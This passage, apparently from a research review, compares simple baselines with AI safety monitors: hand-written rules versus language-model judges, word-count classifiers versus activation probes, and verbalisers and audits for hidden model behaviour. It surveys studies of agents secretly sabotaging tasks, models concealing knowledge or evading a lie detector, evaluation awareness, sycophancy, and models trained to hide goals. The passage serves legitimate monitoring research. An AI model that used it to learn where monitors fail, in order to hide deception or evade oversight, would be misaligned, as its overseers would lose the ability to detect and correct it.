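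The rules weren't frozen either, because the 300 scenarios guided their development. An early version with 22 rules scores 44.3% on them, the same as a program that always answers "allow". The next version, with 46 more rules, scores 94.0%. Yang wrote a second set of 630 scenarios after freezing the rules, but then added rules for the scenarios that the frozen rules missed and kept those scenarios in the test. The paper states that the result isn't a first attempt, but it gives no score from before the additions.

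Even with these additions, the rules let through 22 of the 344 dangerous actions in the second set, while the prompted model let through 6. Without the "warn" scenarios, the model's balanced accuracy is 97.5% and the rules' is 95.7%. AgentTrust is good evidence that rules can come close to a prompted model's accuracy in about 2 milliseconds instead of more than a second, but not that rules are more accurate.

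### Building a structured-extraction baseline

If the amount and the limit are buried in emails, an extraction step comes before the same rule:

```
schema: amount (number or null), limit (number or null),
        and a supporting quotation for each

function judge(transcript, account_record):
    fields = extract(transcript, account_record, schema)
    for each field:
        if its quotation is not in the source: set the field to null
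    return check_payment(fields.amount, fields.limit)
```

The schema should contain the facts that the label depends on and leave the verdict to the rule. A field such as "payment is authorised: yes or no" would move the whole judgement into the extraction step, making the baseline a language-model monitor followed by a trivial rule. Sometimes the extraction step can't avoid judgement. For example, if the policy depends on whether a customer explicitly asked for compensation, a person or model has to interpret the request.

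A text pattern, a small model, a large model or a person can fill in the fields. The extractor should read the same text as the monitor, without the label. The extraction prompt in *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instructs a language model not to judge whether the output is correct overall. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) further separates extraction from judgment. Its system writes a reusable record of each agent's run before it is given any policy, then checks many policies against that record. This makes the fields less likely to contain a verdict, but the record may omit a detail that a later policy needs.

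Extractors should leave a field empty when they can't find the value, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's prompt instructs, because the rule would process a guess as if it were a real value. The designer then has to decide how the rule should treat an empty field. Suppose 10% of the payments have an empty field, equally often in both classes, and the rule is right on 99% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 94.1% whether empty fields count as "flag" or "pass", but its false-positive rate is 10.9% with "flag" and 0.9% with "pass", which makes a large difference to whoever reads the alerts. If an agent can hide the amount deliberately, passing empty fields would also give it an easy way to evade the rule.

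### Checks written by people and by language models

Three studies from outside AI safety have tested such checks in detail, in accounting, web search and the checking of model answers.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) changes one number at a time in the accounts of 43 large US companies. The label is whether the accounts contain a changed number. A program with 15 hand-written checks, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity, raised no false alarms and caught 52.8% of the errors. It caught every mismatch between two statements but only 14.2% of the errors in year-on-year figures, most of which the checks didn't cover.

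With 30 checks, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts, so its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 50%. Some of the added checks assumed that the accounts showed every line. For example, one compared spending on equipment with total investment spending, which also includes acquisitions that the benchmark's accounts didn't list.

Many language models made the same mistake. In nine of fourteen complete runs on a smaller sample, they flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts. GPT-4.1 raised 41 false alarms, and in 39 of them its arithmetic was right but it treated missing lines as errors. The prompt contributed by listing similar simplified checks. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes, partly because some altered figures had suspicious decimals. After Panda rounded them, it caught 79.0% of the errors, still without false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was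 then 89.5%, compared with 75.8% for the 15 checks on the unrounded version. The language model probably added value here because it could distinguish cases where a check didn't apply.

Agichtein and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python programs for each search topic. Each program runs a fixed set of checks on a document, such as whether it contains an exact answer, and a fixed formula converts the results into a grade. The document's final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. They compared the programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same inputs as Opus and graded documents directly. The scores below measure agreement with human assessors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

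| Test collection | Programs | Model judge | Programs, 16 labels per topic | Model judge, 16 labels per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (DL 2022) | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| Long documents (Robust04) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Long documents (TREC-COVID) | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

The programs did as well as the model on short passages, and better when both had labelled examples, but they did worse on long documents. Many of their errors came from relying on specific wording. For a question about "cold bridging" in buildings, every program looked for a phrase such as "thermal bridge" and missed a passage that explained the idea in other words. The programs treated missing evidence as a "no", so on the two development collections they gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that deserved the highest. A single program for all topics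 did much worse than separate programs written for each topic.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had language models write checks, a few Python functions that predict whether another model's answer is correct. Over 20 rounds, each model used the cases its checks got wrong to revise them. On a test of software function calls, F1 rose from 30.1 to 85.1 for GPT-5.4's checks and from 55.6 to 96.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But the method chose checks by their F1 on these same examples, so the final scores mostly measure how well the checks fit those examples.

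They then applied the finished checks, unchanged, to a different model's answers to the same problems. GPT-5.4's function-call checks scored 49.7, no better than its first attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 74.3. Across all models and tasks, the final checks beat the first attempts in 16 of 20 cases. The study doesn't compare them with a prompted model that judges the answers directly, so we can't tell which is the stronger baseline.

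### When the rule repeats the labelling procedure

The main objection to rule baselines is that some of them are guaranteed a perfect score. If a program labelled a payment as a violation because it exceeded the limit, a rule that compares the payment with the limit will agree with every label. No other method can score higher, so if the rule outscores a language model, that doesn't show that rules are better at detecting wrongdoing.

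*SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts when agents will break safety rules. Fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity supplied 85% of its labels for individual steps, and a language model supplied the rest. Anyone who copied those rules would match at least 85% of the labels. The rules don't use the contents of an email, so they give it the same label whether or not the agent removed the private details before sending it. A monitor that read the email and correctly classified it as harmless could therefore be marked wrong.

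To recognise a circular rule, an evaluator should find out how the labels were produced and compare that procedure with the rule. A perfect or nearly perfect score is a warning sign, especially if the only errors are on cases labelled by a different procedure. The most direct test is to have reviewers relabel a sample of cases without seeing the rule, including some where the rule and common sense might disagree. For example, a manager may have sent an email approving a payment above the limit. If the payment is a violation under both the rule and the original label, but the reviewers disagree, the rule's high score partly reflects a mistake it shares with the labels.

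Circularity doesn't matter when the labelling rule is exactly what the user cares about. For example, a company that wants no payment above an account's limit should use the one-line comparison, even though it matches the labels by construction. But the sensitivity of a file is only a rough stand-in for harm, so agreement with labels based on it is much less useful.

A high score from a circular rule still shows that the input contains enough evidence to reach the labels, and that simple code can use it. Xu's membership check is close to circular, because the test program creates each wrong-type leak by taking a value from another field's list. The check isn't an impressive detector, but its score rules out missing evidence as the reason for the models' errors. If a new monitor scores below such a rule, its developers can't use these cases to justify it and would have to show that it helps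 on cases the rule doesn't cover.

A baseline that applies known rules also doesn't necessarily outperform the method being tested. Panda calls the 15 accounting checks a ceiling because they catch every violation of the relationships they cover, but they missed nearly half of the errors.

A rule can reveal problems in a language model's labels. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to find situations in which agents break a policy. During training, the number of times a language-model judge flagged an agent for changing a record without confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A fixed rule for the same policy found none of these to be violations. The paper takes this as a sign that the trained model had learned to exploit the judge, although such rules can also miss real violations.

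### Who deserves the credit for extraction

Suppose the spending limits in the payment example are scattered across emails, in phrases such as "same cap as last year, plus ten percent". The following scores are invented:

| Who reads the emails | Who decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Rule | 70% |
| Large language model | Rule | 95% |
| A person | Rule | 99% |
| Large language model | The same model | 92% |

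A paper that compared only the first and last rows would report a 22-point lead for the language-model monitor. But the rule scores 95% when the same model fills in its fields. Filling in the fields more accurately adds 25 points, and then letting the model make the decision loses 3. The task needs a capable model, but the gain comes from that model's ability to read, which a buyer can get without the new monitor. If the monitor's developers trained the model further, they should also have the original version fill in the fields, so that they can claim credit for any improvement in the fields due to their training.

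The row where a person fills in the fields separates mistakes in reading from gaps in the rules. *LabGuard* (2026), which translates written laboratory safety rules into structured fields and then into fixed monitors, includes a similar test. With correct fields, the monitors caught all 54 unsafe scenarios that the schema covered. Another 16 needed kinds of monitor that the system lacked, such as one that tracks heat-releasing reactions. Better extraction alone could therefore raise the share caught to at most 54 of 70, or 77%.

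A language model that writes the rules also contributes to their performance, even if the finished rules run without it. Agichtein and colleagues show a program for the question of when the Salvation Army was founded, and it contains the years 1865 and 1878. The program takes little compute to run, but the facts in it came from Claude Opus 5.5. When the weaker GPT-OSS-120B wrote the programs, agreement with human assessors was at most 0.486 on the three collections used for development and the pilot test, compared with 0.483 to 0.653 for Opus.

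Opus is also a more capable model than Sonnet, which did the direct grading. The programs' lead on short passages could therefore come from writing explicit rules or from using a better model to write them. Having Opus grade a sample of the same passages directly would help separate these explanations.

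## Small text classifiers against probes of a model's activations

Nobody can write a short rule that decides whether an assistant is flattering its user or whether its answer will be right. For labels like these, the simplest baseline is a small classifier trained on labelled text. This baseline is especially useful for checking probes, because a model computes its activations from text. The activations therefore contain a lot of information about the words, and a probe may score well using only that information.

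### How TF-IDF works

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the collection:

weight = (times the word occurs in this text) × ln(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 chatbot replies, and the task is to tell refusals from answers. The word "the" occurs in all 1,000 replies, "sorry" in 100 and "cutoff" in 10. In a reply that uses "the" 12 times, "sorry" twice and "cutoff" once, the three words get weights of 0, 4.6 and 4.6. "The" gets no weight because it occurs in every reply, and one use of "cutoff" counts as much as two of "sorry" because it is rarer. Most software also adds small corrections and rescales each text so that long ones don't dominate.

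Logistic regression multiplies each weight by a coefficient, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z. It converts z into a probability using 1 / (1 + e^−z). If the constant is −3 and the coefficients are 0.5 for "sorry" and 0.4 for "cutoff", then z = −3 + 2.30 + 1.84 = 1.14, and the reply has a 76% chance of being a refusal. Training chooses the constant and coefficients that best fit the labelled examples.

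A linear probe usually applies the same logistic regression to activations instead of word weights. When both methods use the same text and training labels, comparing them shows what the activations offer beyond word counts.

### Counting only the margin

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) studies what a model's activations reveal just before it answers a factual question. It credits a probe only with its margin over the strongest of four baselines. The first is TF-IDF on the question. The second uses numeric features of the question's text, the third adds the question's subject area, and the fourth also adds a category that indicates how hard the question should be.

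The rule makes the biggest difference for a probe that detects whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends. On the model Qwen3-1.7B, this probe is right 98.2% of the time, 36 points above the 62.2% from always answering "after". But nearly every question about later events names a year, and a classifier that reads only the question is right 95.2% of the time, which leaves the probe a lead of 3 points.

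In predicting whether Qwen's answer will be correct, the probe beats the best baseline by 2.4 points on all 784 questions but trails it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones. Both differences are within the normal variation between test splits. Small positive margins are also suspect because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers but is compared with the best of only four baselines, so a probe with no real signal would tend to come out slightly ahead.

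The margin is larger for predicting whether the model will refuse or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). It is 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is again within the noise. Qwen's refusals nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The ten words and word fragments that score highest along the probe's direction are all versions of "as", so the probe is apparently detecting the word the model is about to write.

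A monitor could get the same information by waiting for that word. In a sample of 60 replies, all 30 refusals and 3 of the 30 wrong answers began with a typical refusal opening. A rule that checked for such an opening would have a balanced accuracy of 95% on this sample, compared with 87.4% for the probe on the full set. The probe's advantage is that it produces its result slightly earlier.

Margins also vary a lot between models. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the margin for predicting correctness is 24.9 points on Llama and 4.4 on Qwen. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model larger than Llama has a margin of only 5.8 points. Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to get confidently wrong, which may have made its activations more informative. A small margin on one model is therefore weak evidence about probes on others.

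### Sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies sycophancy in short, constructed conversations. The user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or declines to endorse the opinion, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's not correct." GPT-5 labelled whether the assistant then gave in. The scores below are AUROC.

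| Model | Kind of sycophancy | TF-IDF | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The small gaps aren't surprising, because assistants that give in often write something like "You're right", and the researchers had shortened each reply to the part that best showed whether the assistant gave in.

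Baez and colleagues conclude from the remaining gaps, particularly Llama's, that the activations must contain something that can't be recovered from the text. That doesn't follow, because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so a good enough reader could reproduce nearly all of them. Part of the 0.08 gap may also come from earlier messages in the conversation, because the probe used activations from the end of the whole conversation, while TF-IDF received only the assistant's last reply.

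The paper's main finding, that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently, needs the same control. A Llama probe trained on factual sycophancy scores only 0.61 on opinion sycophancy, and the reverse test gives 0.70. On Gemma, the scores are 0.91 and 0.87. Llama's low scores could mean that it has two representations, or just that it uses different words to concede a fact than to adopt an opinion. Testing whether TF-IDF also fails to transfer would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers tested each TF-IDF classifier only on the kind of sycophancy it was trained on. They have other evidence for two representations, because changing Llama's activations along one kind's direction had much less effect on the other kind.

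### Predicting correctness with difficulty held fixed

A probe that predicts whether an answer will be right can succeed by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested how much of a probe's score this explains. The model, Ouro-RLTT, attempted synthetic logic puzzles, and the probe read its activations over the first 48 tokens (words or word fragments) of its reasoning, before it stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used only the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens.

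The model fails more often on harder puzzles, but this baseline had no information about difficulty. Prompt length and the number of proof steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including these two and which answer option was correct. The correct option is granted information, since nobody would have it for a new puzzle, but Kirin included it because the activations turned out to encode it.

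| Input | AUROC on the new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities and six facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.734 |

Subtracting the first score from the second gives almost zero, while adding the activations to the baseline gains 0.053. The second calculation follows the same logic as conditional probing and measures what the probe adds. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain may be noise. The interval also depended on the arbitrary order in which the computer broke ties when it split the puzzles into groups, and it excluded zero under 16 of 31 such orders.

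Kirin also found an error that could affect other studies. Earlier versions of the combined classifier compressed the activations and the baseline's features together. Because there were 24,576 activation values and only a handful of baseline features, the baseline features kept about 0.01% of the weight in one test. The combined classifier was then effectively just a probe, so it couldn't show how much the baseline already explained.

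A within-question test removes the effect of difficulty by comparing answers to the same puzzle. Ouro answered each puzzle four times. For puzzles with both right and wrong answers, Kirin paired a right answer with a wrong one and counted how often the probe scored the right one higher. A classifier that only recognises hard puzzles would score 50%. The probe scored 74% on 73 pairs it hadn't trained on, so it was detecting something besides difficulty. The baseline with the six facts scored 52%.

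But TF-IDF scored 75% on the same pairs, using the prompt and the same 48 tokens. Both may have been detecting signs of haste, because in 78% of all 237 pairs the wrong answer's conclusion came sooner. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so haste is only a plausible explanation. The within-question signal may also be specific to this model and task. The probe scored 57% on a sibling model and 53% on school mathematics problems, and both intervals include 50%.

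### Evaluation awareness and prompt format

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. To find out whether models represent this difference, researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But the two also differ in format, because benchmark questions often have a fixed layout with lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the purpose and format of prompts separately, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

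| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was trained only on the first and third groups. With all four groups weighted equally, its balanced accuracy is about 51%, so it detected the format but almost nothing about the purpose. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

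The second probe looks much better, but Devbunova didn't compare either probe with a text classifier. The dialogue lines all come from one dataset and are shorter than the other prompts, and a single language model wrote all the rewritten messages. A probe could learn to recognise these sources. An opening line such as a greeting contains no sign that it belongs to a test, so the 100% probably reflects the line's source more than any awareness of evaluation. Training a TF-IDF classifier on the same four groups would be an easy way to check.

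### Where word counts do much worse

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify conversations in which a mistake by the model could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained a probe on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other datasets. The probe far outperformed several word-count classifiers, the best of which combined TF-IDF with a support vector machine, a simple classifier.

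The probe's lead over TF-IDF is real, but the training data favoured the probe. The researchers had used a word-count classifier to remove examples whose labels were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". This was a sensible way to stop the probe from relying on those words, but it also removed much of what TF-IDF could have learned. In another experiment, 32 examples from the test sources were enough to improve the probe, but the researchers never gave TF-IDF such examples.

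The probe still relied partly on single words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency".

Language models were stronger baselines than word counts. The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, while Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activations it read, scored 0.929 when prompted to judge the conversations itself. Another table in the paper gives the prompted model 0.970, so its lead may be larger. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B also beat the probe, but a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B did worse. The probe may still be the better choice for a company that already runs the 70B model, because it needs about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor.

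Word counts did even worse in *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), which tries to find the sentence at which a model's reasoning commits to deceiving someone. The researchers cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model continue it 50 times, and measured how often it deceived. A sentence is a commitment point if the share of deceptive continuations rises by more than 30 percentage points after it, say from 20% to 60%. The researchers did this in five settings, including a card game and a used-car sale, then trained the classifiers on four and tested whether they could find commitment points in the fifth.

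Across four models, the best TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of 0.544, close to chance. Classifiers that used the activations scored between 0.645 and 0.714, and adding measures of the model's attention patterns raised the best score to 0.755. Probes transferred better than word counts here, but the test is especially hard for a classifier based on word counts because the words that signal a bluff at cards have little to do with hiding a car's defects.

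The evidence was also visible in the text. The majority of crowd workers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the reasoning they read stopped just before the commitment point, and in 78.7% when it included the sentence at that point. A language model reading the same text might therefore do well, but Merrill and Srivastava tested only one text baseline, TF-IDF.

### A stricter text baseline

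A bag of words ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the agent paid before it asked" from "the agent asked before it paid". Counting two-word phrases would separate these sentences, but it wouldn't connect an approval at the start of a long transcript with a payment at the end. TF-IDF also ignores words that never occurred in its training data and treats synonyms as unrelated.

The model behind a probe can do all of these things, so a probe can beat TF-IDF even if the text contains all the evidence.

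A fine-tuned language model is a stricter test than TF-IDF because it can learn to use word order and context. It should train on the same labels as the probe and receive everything in the monitored model's context up to the point where the probe reads. In Kirin's first set of puzzles, the probe scored 0.758, well above TF-IDF's 0.641 but slightly below the 0.770 scored by a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a model designed for reading tasks.

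Testing one fine-tuned model isn't enough, though. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B scored only 0.552 on the same task. DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, while the probe's stayed at 0.777. With fewer than 600 puzzles, a low score may only mean that the training went badly. Researchers should try several models and choose among them on validation data, as they would for the probe. If the fine-tuned model matches or beats the probe, the probe's remaining advantage is that it needs less compute.

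### Knowledge that a model conceals

When a model deliberately gives a wrong answer, its text may contain too little evidence of this, because a model that can't answer the question could write the same thing. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) reads the activations at each option of a multiple-choice question. The method takes questions the model is known to answer correctly and computes the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect options. It then uses this difference as a direction to find the option that the model seems to recognise as correct. If the model gives a different option, that suggests concealment.

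In one experiment, a prompt told Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly. A detector based on the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.99 when the model gave its wrong answers with low confidence, but only 0.68 when it gave them with high confidence. A detector based on the model's activations stayed near 0.95 in both cases. This result comes from one model and one kind of concealment, and the output detector used measures such as the highest probability, not the words of the answer.

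Other experiments did include a text-only baseline. The task was to separate wrong answers that concealed knowledge from answers to questions the model didn't know. The scores are AUROC. Dingeto gives no combined score for the first model.

| Altered model | Text only | Output probabilities and other behaviour | Activations | Behaviour and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.718 | – |
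| Answers correctly only with a password | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Altered by "circuit breaking", which disrupts its answers | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

Probes of the activations clearly outperform the text classifiers. The activations also add predictive information beyond the model's behaviour, even in the last row, where they score slightly lower than behaviour when used alone.

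The table lacks one same-information baseline, which is to ask the original model, from before the alteration, the same questions. An auditor already needs that model to calibrate the internal detector. If the original model gives the same answer however the options are ordered, and the altered model gives a different one, the altered model is probably concealing something. Dingeto used nearly the same procedure to decide which questions counted as known, so this rule would probably match most of the labels.

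The rule would fail, however, if the altered model had lost the knowledge, because it would also answer wrongly where the original was right. Activations can help distinguish lost knowledge from concealed knowledge. In the three altered models, the method identified the concealed answer 85% to 93% of the time. After a procedure meant to remove the knowledge, its success rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. But the rate also fell to 34% for a model trained to evade the detector, which could still answer the questions, so a low rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

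### Probes against prompted monitors

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes with language-model monitors on agents that were secretly working on a second task. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for false statements. To judge an agent's action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

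The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two test environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On the agent Qwen3.5-397B, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

The probe and the text monitors didn't have the same information. The monitors read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The probe read activations, which depend on the whole context, including the system prompt. If the system prompt contained the instruction to pursue the secret task, the probe had indirect access to it. An agent that chose sabotage by itself would have no such instruction, so the experiment would have given the probe an artificial advantage. Giving a text monitor the system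 prompt would show how much that access matters. Providers also blocked many of the requests to some of the strongest competing monitors, so the comparison was a poor test of them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case in which a reader could not identify lies from the text alone. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it, so the same denial was a lie only when that model gave it. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. To match this, a text monitor would need information about how each model had been trained.

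The researchers also tested a simple baseline with access to the model. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. It used information from inside the models but didn't require a trained probe. But the best probes outperformed it at detecting sabotage.

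## Explanations of activations and auditing tools against the text alone

Verbalisation methods output sentences rather than a number, as a probe does. A second language model, the verbaliser, answers questions about a target model's activations, so an auditor can ask in plain English what those activations represent. As with probes, the obvious baseline reads only the text, and here it is a language model that answers the same question.

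Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two verbalisation methods against this baseline. Privileged information here means information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. The first method, Patchscopes, takes the activation of one token in the target model and inserts it into the verbaliser's computation, alongside a prompt such as "The name of the city is". It needs no training if the two models are copies of each other. The second, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations, then inserts the activations of every token from one layer.

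### Six tasks that the text already answers

Earlier papers had evaluated verbalisers on six simple tasks: naming a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product, and a star's constellation. In the currency task, for example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to produce "dollar" from the target's activations. Li and colleagues gave the baseline, an untrained copy of the same model, the text and the question. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

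| Method | Input besides the question | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On Llama 3, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on the two athlete tasks (0.66 against 0.59 and 0.84 against 0.76) and worse on foods (0.45 against 0.58). The scoring favoured the verbalisers. An answer had to appear within 20 tokens, which penalised the baseline's longer replies. Patchscopes also got one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser and needed only one to be right.

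A verbaliser could do well on these tasks by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering from the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, then gave its reconstructions to an ordinary Llama 3, which saw no activations. Llama 3's accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's. Reconstructions from a single activation were rougher and gave an accuracy of at most about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes with many attempts and about 0.1 for Patchscopes with one attempt.

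This doesn't prove that verbalisers work by reconstruction, but a good score on such tasks can't rule it out. The problem also affects activation oracles, a newer kind of verbaliser made by fine-tuning a copy of the target to answer questions about the target's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists reconstruction among the reasons they are hard to evaluate, and introduces AObench, a test suite designed to resist it.

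### When the two models know different things

The verbaliser's answers can also come from its own training. If it answers "dollar", it may be using what it learned about the United States rather than anything the target learned. Li and colleagues separated these two sources by training only the target on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes.

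In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so a name was a clue to the country. LIT got 72% of countries right and the text baseline got 36%. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. In a third version, with invented attributes as well as invented people, neither verbaliser got any answers right, although the target had learned the facts. LIT's 72% therefore came mostly from guessing the country from the name.

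The researchers then trained the verbaliser on a set of invented facts too, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35% when the target had also been trained on these facts, and 27% and 37% when it had not. A verbaliser that reported only the target's knowledge would have failed in the second case, so these scores are evidence of the verbaliser's knowledge, not the target's.

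The experiment is less conclusive about whether verbalisers miss information that is clearly present in the activations. A linear probe trained on the informed target's activations averaged only 25%, so there may have been little information for a verbaliser to find.

### Picking the true account

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. A verbaliser writes an English explanation of an activation, and a reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

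Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this reward can't guarantee explanations a person can rely on. Suppose the verbaliser writes "copyright" wherever "trademark" would be correct, and the reconstructor reverses the swap. The reconstruction is as good as before, but a human reader would be misled. The same is true of any consistent exchange of one text for another.

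Denamganaï therefore tested whether the explanations help a monitor tell true accounts from false ones. The target, Qwen2.5-7B, processed 96 conversations between users and ChatGPT from the WildChat dataset. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. A monitor's score is the share of false versions that it ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

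These line-ups can give away the answer without any evidence, because every false version is an edit of the true one. To measure this, Denamganaï ran each monitor again with evidence from a different conversation. The result is the shuffled-evidence floor. A language model that read the wrong transcript still scored 0.603, and with the right transcript it scored 0.999. The normalised gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the evidence closes:

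(score − floor) / (1 − floor) = (0.999 − 0.603) / (1 − 0.603) = 99.7%

| Evidence | Monitor | Score | Floor | Gain | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Language model | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Transcript | Small entailment model | 0.815 | 0.501 | 62.9% | – |
| Explanation | Language model | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Explanation | Reconstructor | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
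| Activation | Reconstructor | 0.537 | 0.438 | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Activation | Linear probe | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

To act as a monitor, the reconstructor turns each account into an activation and measures how close that activation is to the evidence. Monitors without the transcript gained at most about 18% on Qwen and 28% on a second model, Gemma-3-12B. On Qwen, most of these gains disappeared when the true account no longer shared wording with the false ones.

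The floor matters most for a reconstructor taken from Gemma's autoencoder. On the reworded accounts, it scored 0.721, the best of any monitor without the transcript, but its floor was 0.699 and its gain of 7.3% was within the noise.

The explanations did convey the gist. When the false accounts described other conversations, all but one of the Qwen monitors that used explanations or activations gained 58% to 74%. The exception was a small entailment model. The others could identify the conversation but few of its details.

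The transcript was bound to be more useful than the activations or explanations, because it shows which account is true and both of those derive from it. The test also favored the transcript by keeping only false versions that a language model had rejected after reading it. The experiment's contribution is to measure this advantage. A small entailment model with the transcript gained more than three times as much as any Qwen monitor without it.

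### Models that report on themselves

Some researchers skip the second model and ask the target about its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a correct report introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning nobody could give the answer from the input alone. The second is that the report must come from a representation of the model's own states, not just from ordinary processing that happens to produce the right answer.

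Several earlier experiments fail the first condition. In one, researchers used a model's activations to measure how strongly it favours its stored knowledge over a false claim in the prompt, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict which group each example fell into. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time on one version of the measure and 42% on another. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 57% and 50% of the time.

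Another kind of experiment meets the first condition by design. Researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether anyone has tampered with them. The input contains no evidence of the tampering. But in the original design, only the tampered states were unusual, so a model that detected anything unusual would pass. Singh and colleagues also tested prompts that push the model towards a concept without changing its activations directly. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these cases too, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from tampering.

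### Audits for hidden behaviour

In the tests so far, the baseline could read a text but not question the target, whereas a real auditor can usually do both. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess when asked.

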